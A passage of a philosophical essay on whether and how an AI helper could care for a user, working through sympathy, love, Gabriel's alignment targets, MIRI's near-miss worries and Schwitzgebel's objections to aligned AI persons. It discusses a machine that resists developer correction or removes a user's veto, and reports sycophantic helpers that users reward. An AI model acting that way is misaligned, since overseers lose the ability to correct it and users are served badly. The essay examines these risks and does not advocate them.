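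This is the helper who wants Ana's thanks, and the results suggest that it is hard to get rid of because people can't easily tell it is serving them badly and would reward it in their ratings. The experiments used models from 2025 and measured what people intended to do about their quarrels soon afterwards, so they don't show how many friendships suffered. But the incentive they revealed comes from users' own preferences, so a newer model doesn't remove it.

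### Who decides what flourishing is

A developer could respond by training models to promote people's good directly. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that AI research has concentrated on preventing harm. They say a model can pass every safety check and still be sycophantic or distracting. They want researchers to treat human flourishing, including health, meaning, character and close relationships, as a technical target. Their account of flourishing is roughly a list of goods, and they recognize the danger of imposing such a list on people who would choose differently.

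As a safeguard, Laukkonen and colleagues propose that users and communities should decide what a system aims at. Some people may want a system that just follows instructions. Others may choose one that holds them to their long-term goals, as someone might ask a friend to hide the candy. Laukkonen and colleagues contrast this "consented guidance" with goals that experts define or enforce on people's behalf. It works well for people who know their own weaknesses, but less well for a depressed man who sees no reason to pursue his own good, since he may never ask for such a system. It also leaves open what the system should do if he does ask for one and later tells it to stop.

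Audrey Tang, a Taiwanese ambassador who works with Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, gives communities more say. The institute's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* applies Tronto's phases of care to AI. Attentiveness becomes noticing the needs of different groups, responsibility means being answerable to them, and competence means acting effectively. Responsiveness means changing course when people object. Solidarity, from Tronto's fifth phase, covers cooperation between groups who disagree. Tang's sixth principle, symbiosis, is that a community should create its own AI as a shared good, with a sense of what is enough.

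The institute compares such a system to a *kami*, a Shinto spirit that quietly watches over one piece of land. Hinton's mother, by contrast, is far more powerful than the people she protects and cares for all of them. A local system would have less power to take over people's lives, and the people it served could tell it when it was getting things wrong. The proposal is still mostly a set of principles. Its precedents are public consultation projects such as Taiwan's vTaiwan, which help groups agree on laws and policies. A village could use a similar project to decide how its machine helpers should treat people who refuse medicine, but Ana might still disagree with the village.

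## Which account could be a machine's goal

Ana could disagree with her village about her tablets, and a machine serving them both would need a goal that dealt with the disagreement. Philosophers developed most accounts of caring by thinking about people who look after a few others. A machine might have no feelings, serve millions of people at once, and be able to change those people and itself. Anyone choosing an account as the machine's goal would have to check that the account still worked under these conditions, gave the machine something definite to promote, and left people able to refuse.

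| Account | Can a machine satisfy it without feelings? | Does it say what to promote? | Can it cover millions of people whose interests conflict? | Does it hold up if the machine can alter people or itself? | Can people still refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | No | Only relief from feelings the machine shares or imagines | Only with a correction for distance | No | Not reliably |
| Concern for the person's sake | Yes if care is a settled motive, no if it includes sadness | The person's good, once someone supplies a theory of it | Yes, as a general love for people | Mostly, if a person's good is more than contentment | Yes if love includes respect |
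| Attentive care | Mostly, though not in Noddings's version | Needs, which the carer finds out case by case | It can reach everyone but can't settle their conflicts | Partly, since the machine could train people to seem satisfied | Usually, but the carer may insist |
| Union | Yes, as linked utilities | A joint good, which also needs a theory | No | No | Only partly, because the parties share decisions |
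| Plain deference | Yes | No | Only once someone ranks the people giving orders | Only if the machine doesn't influence the orders | Yes, for whoever gives the orders |

### Whether a machine has to feel anything

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn", a remark that Rousse quotes. Haugeland was writing about language. According to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, he reasoned that computers have no sense of self that an experience could diminish or enlarge, so they know nothing of guilt, shame or embarrassment and can't make sense of stories that depend on knowing these feelings. Even translating such a story into German requires seeing what is embarrassing about it.

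Chatbots now translate embarrassing stories quite well, which counts against Haugeland if performing well is enough for understanding. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) defends him by treating care and the capacity to take responsibility as necessary for understanding anything, so fluent output wouldn't show that a machine understands. But Ana mostly needs a helper that reliably acts for her good, and whether that requires feeling is a separate question.

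In *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005), Harry Frankfurt calls love "a volitional matter", made up of desires, intentions and commitments. He contrasts caring with an idle wish to flick away a crumb. Someone with that wish wouldn't mind losing it, whereas someone who cares about a thing wants to go on wanting it and takes steps to renew the desire if it fades. On this account, a machine whose goal was a person's good, and which worked to preserve that goal, would seem to qualify as caring about that person.

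A machine might meet Frankfurt's definition of caring too easily. Some antivirus programs restore their own files when someone deletes them, so they protect both the computer and their own tendency to protect it, yet nobody thinks they care about the computer. Frankfurt could answer that they have no desires. He also thinks that caring depends on being able to step back from one's desires and accept or reject them, which probably only humans can do. *Five Theses About Caring* disagrees with him about animals, and concludes that care is a distinct state that isn't an emotion and can't be reduced to belief or desire. Nimtz (2000) reads Frankfurt, too, as treating care as a basic attitude. If care is basic, leaving feelings out of the definition doesn't make it easier to build, because a developer still wouldn't know what to build into the machine.

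The mathematician David Spivak (2026), in *Who cares about a computation?*, suggests something closer to a test. Suppose someone puts a computer in charge of a patient and defines success as detecting a heartbeat. The computer could install a device that plays heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. A person who cared would realise that the measure no longer had anything to do with the patient, and would rush to check on the patient. Spivak thinks present computers don't care in this sense but expects that someone will eventually invent one that does. The patient's condition would have to bother the machine, and treating the patient would have to be the easiest way to stop the bother. He says he doesn't know how to specify this, and suspects that it is the hard part. Linked utilities don't provide it, since the agent can often stop minding more easily by looking away than by helping.

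White thinks love combines a tenderness that makes us vulnerable to what happens to the other person with a habit of treating that person's interests as strong reasons to act. A machine without feelings could have only the habit, so it would mislead Ana if it told her it was sorry. She might miss the tenderness, but whether anyone rings her doctor depends on the habit.

### What the machine would aim at

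In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel lists six things an AI system could aim to follow. A helper would treat Ana's refill differently depending on which of the six it aimed to follow.

| Aim | What Ana's helper does | Gabriel's main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Cancels, even if she wrote "cancel" by mistake | King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
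| Expressed intentions | Checks for a mistake, then cancels | People can intend something harmful or misinformed |
| Revealed preferences | Cancels if she keeps leaving the tablets in the packet | Behaviour may reflect addiction, malice or low expectations |
| Informed preferences | Does what she would want if she were rational and knew the figures | A well-informed person can still want to harm herself or others |
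| Interests | Renews if the tablets are good for her overall | Her interests don't settle what others are owed |
| Values | Does what is morally right, as she or her society sees it | Someone has to choose the values |

Obedience covers following a person's instructions and intentions, while concern for a person's sake is closest to serving their interests. Following preferences could belong to either, because a machine might do it out of deference or, on a desire theory of welfare, to benefit the person. Gabriel thinks interests have the advantage that people agree fairly widely on basics such as health, shelter, education and relationships. His rough limit for any acceptable system is that it not act against human interests. But he doesn't think interests are enough, since it could be in Ana's interest for her helper to steal from the neighbour.

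Gabriel prefers values partly because they can combine a person's direction with fixed limits. He cites, for example, Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, under which a robot must obey people unless obeying would harm a human being. But Asimov's first law also forbids a robot to stand by while someone comes to harm, so a robot that thought the tablets worth taking would have to renew them against Ana's wishes. Letting welfare override obedience in this way protects people from harmful orders, but it also removes their right to make bad choices about their own lives.

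### Loving all the Millers

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds the question of whose wellbeing should count besides the user's. Frankfurt describes love as devotion to a particular person, so his account is a poor model for a machine that serves a country. White describes a kind of love that could extend to everyone.

In White's example, Jack Miller goes to a family reunion at some inconvenience and buys toys for all the Miller children, although he hasn't met many of them and isn't sure how many there are. White concludes that Jack loves the Millers in general, whoever they are. He doesn't love the family as a single thing, like a patriarch who cares about its name and property but ignores its unimportant members. He also doesn't love each Miller individually, because he couldn't love a child in that way without knowing that the child existed. His love automatically includes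 a baby born yesterday and his uncle Gary, whose bigoted opinions he can hardly stand. It also gives him no reason to favour one Miller over another. White then describes an ideal of loving all human beings in the same way.

White argues that someone with such love would not trade one person's good against another's. Suppose Sophie steals medicine from her friend Jan because her friend Eva would gain moderately more from it than Jan would lose. Jan could reasonably feel unloved. So could Eva, since Sophie would have stolen from her if Jan had stood to gain more. General love differs from Sophie's love for her friends only in being for many people, and White thinks this is no reason to start making such trades. Love for a *group* would be different, as when a baseball fan wants the team to sacrifice one player so that it can win.

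A machine that maximized total welfare would do on a large scale what Sophie did. If a ruined life counts as a loss of 100, and sparing someone a slight headache as a gain of 0.001, it would ruin one person's life to spare a million people a headache, because the gains would total 1,000. A machine with White's general love would not ruin the one person's life to spare the others a headache.

White's argument is convincing about headaches but less so when lives are at stake. Someone can think of five people as separate individuals and still believe that five deaths are worse than one. White allows for this by leaving open how strict the constraints are. If one Miller will die without a medicine that another doesn't need, Jack may be able to take it without being unloving. If he can cure either one headache or five, he would plausibly cure five. A developer would still have to decide at what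 point between these cases the constraints stop applying.

White also argues that love includes respect for people's choices. Suppose your friend is seeing a man who is bad for him, and you could end the relationship by pretending you saw the man with someone else. The lie would be unloving even if it left your friend better off, because people make choices as well as having welfare, and loving them means responding to both. Friends do interfere in each other's lives more than strangers do, but White thinks the friendship permits this, rather than love. For example, a woman who still loves her former wife after a bitter divorce no longer has the right to interfere in her life.

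This creates a problem for Hinton's comparison of advanced AI to a mother. On White's view, a mother may overrule her child because of their relationship, and an estranged parent who loves the child just as much may not. A machine that loved everybody would therefore have no more right to overrule Ana than the divorced woman has to overrule her former wife, unless Ana had given it that right.

White doesn't recommend that most people love everyone. Keerthi, whose son is dying of leukaemia, has no time or feeling left for her friends. Someone who loved all human beings would always be in the same position, because someone would always be in desperate need. White thinks people should come as close to the ideal as their other loves allow, and at least respect everyone. A machine has no family to neglect and can run in many copies, so this reason mostly doesn't apply to it. But a machine that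 loved everyone equally would be a poor helper for Ana, because it would keep leaving her to help people who were worse off. Someone would have to assign it to her, as a hospital assigns a nurse to a ward.

Attentive care doesn't settle conflicts either, even if a machine could talk to every person separately. If Ana needs to sleep in the mornings and the boy upstairs can only practise his trumpet then, listening to both will show the machine how much each minds, but not who should give way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes treating preferences as evidence of people's values and reasons, and looking for terms on which people with different values could agree to live together. Ana and the boy might accept a rule that he practises only after ten, even though neither would have asked for it.

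### The case for obedience, and against it

Given these difficulties, developers might prefer a machine that follows instructions and leaves moral decisions to people. Being better at mathematics or medicine doesn't obviously make anyone better at deciding what is right, and few people would want professors of ethics to replace juries. A good judge applies a clear law even if she would have voted against it, and relies on her own sense of justice only where the law doesn't cover the case or contradicts itself. A machine could treat its instructions the same way.

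People sometimes break unjust laws, and societies are often better for it. But if one person's conscience is mistaken, others usually resist, while a mistake in a widely used machine could appear in millions of places on the same day. A society could keep the benefits of conscience by reserving certain jobs, such as judge or army officer, for human beings who can refuse. People can also change an obedient machine's instructions if they find that they gave it the wrong ones.

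The main weakness of this case is that an obedient machine is only as good as whoever gives it orders. It would help the nephew who is quietly spending the old man's savings. Tyrants have always needed clerks and soldiers, some of whom refuse orders, and obedient machines could replace them. Reserving some jobs for humans protects people only if a tyrant can't do without those jobs. Gabriel adds that a very fast system may have to act before anyone can instruct it.

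Instructions also suit some purposes better than others. Ana can easily tell a machine to find a cheaper pharmacy, but she might struggle to tell it what would make her mornings feel worth getting up for. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) argues that following instructions literally isn't enough when preferences are incomplete, conflicting or strategically expressed. Chakraborty proposes instead a relationship that benefits both humans and machines and is supervised by institutions. In simulations, this did well with moderate supervision, while too little or too much could lead to domination or hold back development. The simulations show only what follows from the model's assumptions, not how real institutions would perform.

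The case for obedience is strongest for public decisions and for machines that haven't been tested yet. It is weaker for Ana's helper. A machine that only obeyed would never override her, but unless she asked, it also wouldn't tell her that the tablets come in a lower dose.

### Caring in slightly the wrong way

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns against rushing to build superintelligent machines, doubts that developers could make a machine care in the right way. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that behaving well 95% of the time doesn't make a machine 95% good. A very powerful machine that shared every human value except the love of novelty might give people the same best day over and over.

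A machine that cared a little about "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including the first wish for everyone to die. It might keep people apart so that they couldn't hurt each other, hold them forever to the values of the 2020s, or count worms as people and build a paradise for worms. It might also edit people to suit its other preferences, much as humans who love nature might still edit out parasites that eat animals alive. MIRI offers these as illustrations rather than predictions. It mostly doesn't expect a machine to care even this much, and doubts that such concern would survive once the machine began to reflect and modify itself.

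The examples show many ways to miss the target, but not how likely training is to produce any of them. They also assume a machine powerful enough to leave people out of its decisions. People could correct a weaker machine after a near miss, as parents and children correct each other. MIRI answers that humans share a great many values without noticing, so their mistakes about one another tend to be small.

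MIRI also gives a partial reply to its own objection. A machine could be given the goal of doing whatever people are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser, so nobody would have to list every human value. MIRI calls this "do what we mean" and thinks it is possible in principle but well beyond current methods. MIRI thinks it is more important that a machine let people correct it when they find a mistake, and expects this willingness to be hard to maintain as machines become more capable.

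In several of MIRI's examples of bad outcomes, a machine does something to people that they would refuse. A firm limit on overriding people would rule out editing them, separating them or holding them to old values. It wouldn't stop a machine from granting a destructive wish, which is a failure of care. The examples therefore give some support to a goal that includes both care and a right to refuse, though they don't show that anyone could train a machine to have that goal.

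### Klara and the willing cow

Even if developers achieved this goal, Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) thinks the result could be a moral disaster of another kind. In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, he gives the example of Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara has humanlike emotions and intelligence, and her makers designed her to live for a girl called Josie. She ends up in a junkyard, contentedly remembering her years of service. A cruder example is Douglas Adams's talking cow, which recommends parts of its body to diners and cheerfully goes off to shoot itself.

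Schwitzgebel argues that a safe and aligned system can't reject its designers' values or rebel against oppression, and that any system with human-like moral standing should be able to do both. So no system with that standing should be safe and aligned. Klara's happiness doesn't refute this, because her makers left her unable to appreciate that she matters as much as Josie. He accepts that classical utilitarians, who count only pleasure and suffering, will probably disagree.

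Steve Petersen had defended AI servitude by arguing that a machine could reasonably choose to wash dishes for people, as some human employees do. Schwitzgebel responds with the example of Cam, a man who has tidied his university's cafeteria since the 1980s and spends his weekends riding a motorcycle through the desert. Cam doesn't lack self-respect, but he would leave if his job became intolerable, and he wouldn't give up his motorcycle just because someone else wanted it. A machine like Cam would be an equal, so it wouldn't be safe in the sense developers want.

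Cam's example suggests that the objection applies more to unconditional deference than to care. A nurse can care deeply about her patients and still go home when her shift ends. Schwitzgebel thinks a soldier who dies to save a child is admirable, but that dying to save the child's left hand would be a mistake. A machine could likewise care about people while giving its own interests some weight. But this would conflict with Hinton's proposal. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) quotes him as saying that a superintelligent machine must "care about us more than it cares about itself".

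Another reply, which Schwitzgebel accepts, is to build only machines that aren't persons, but it is hard to know which machines those are. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) reports a 2020 survey in which about 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards consciousness in future AI systems, and 22% rejected it or leaned against it. Building machines without consciousness might not be enough. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that AI agents that remember, plan and act already have a welfare of their own, whether or not they are conscious, and *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that a machine could in principle be a person before anyone settled whether it was sentient.

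Under Schwitzgebel's rule for uncertain cases, no one should design a system to be safe and aligned unless they know that it lacks human-like moral standing. He doesn't expect anyone to work out how to tell whether a system has such standing within twenty years. Because building powerful systems that are not safe would be reckless, the rule is a strong argument against building systems of uncertain standing. He allows an exception if a single safe, human-like superintelligence were the only way to save humanity. Hinton might think his proposal comes close to meeting that condition, but a company selling household assistants couldn't think that of its products.

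### Care as the aim, refusal as the limit

A combined goal would have a machine do what is best for Ana, among the options that don't override a decision that is hers to make. She could veto an action on those grounds, but she couldn't command the machine to do whatever she wanted. Like the flatmate asked to buy blades, the machine could still refuse to help someone harm himself. Cancelling a refill is a refusal of treatment, even though it looks like a command, so a helper who kept delivering the tablets would be ignoring that refusal.

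A veto differs from a heavy penalty, which a large enough gain can outweigh. If a machine gave overriding Ana a penalty of 1,000, it would still override her for a gain of 1,001. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* treats care itself as a boundary that, like a veto, should never become worth crossing, however valuable the machine's own goals grow. Such boundaries work better against overriding a refusal than against causing harm, because nearly everything carries some risk of harm. If driving a patient to a clinic has a one in a million chance of injuring her, a machine that may never risk harm can't drive anyone. If the machine may accept that risk and drives 100,000 patients, it has nearly a one in ten chance of injuring at least one of them.

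A machine whose goal was to keep Ana taking her tablets could respect her veto and still influence her decision. If the tablets lower her risk of a stroke from 20% to 14%, it could truthfully tell her that they cut the risk by nearly a third, that they cut it by six percentage points, or that they prevent no stroke for 94 of every 100 people who take them. The first would probably keep her on the tablets, and the last might not. The limit would therefore have to cover how the machine influences her as well as whether it obeys her. Telling her all three would be a reasonable start, but there might be no complete and neutral way to present a choice that involves more than a single risk.

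When many people are involved, the limit also has to specify who decides what. One resident shouldn't be able to veto a new bus route, even though it passes her window, and a majority shouldn't be able to decide that she must take her tablets. Drawing this line requires a view about rights, or a procedure that people accept, because care doesn't determine who should decide.

The combination is least stable if the machine can change itself. In the choir example, a helper who cared only about Ana's welfare had less reason to consult her the better he knew her. A machine that cared only about her welfare, and had the veto as a separate rule, would also have more reason to remove the rule as its judgment improved. The rule would therefore have to forbid the machine from removing it as well as from violating it.

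Frankfurt describes desires that people refuse to accept as their own and treat as outlaws. A machine might come to treat the veto much the same way, as something that kept it from looking after Ana properly. The combination would be more stable if White is right that respecting people's choices is part of loving them. The machine would then have no motive to remove the veto for Ana's sake, since overriding her would already be a failure to care about her. If it cared as Frankfurt describes, it would also try to keep both its respect and its concern for her. But it might then resist developers who wanted to change either one, even developers who had found that it was caring about her in slightly the wrong way.
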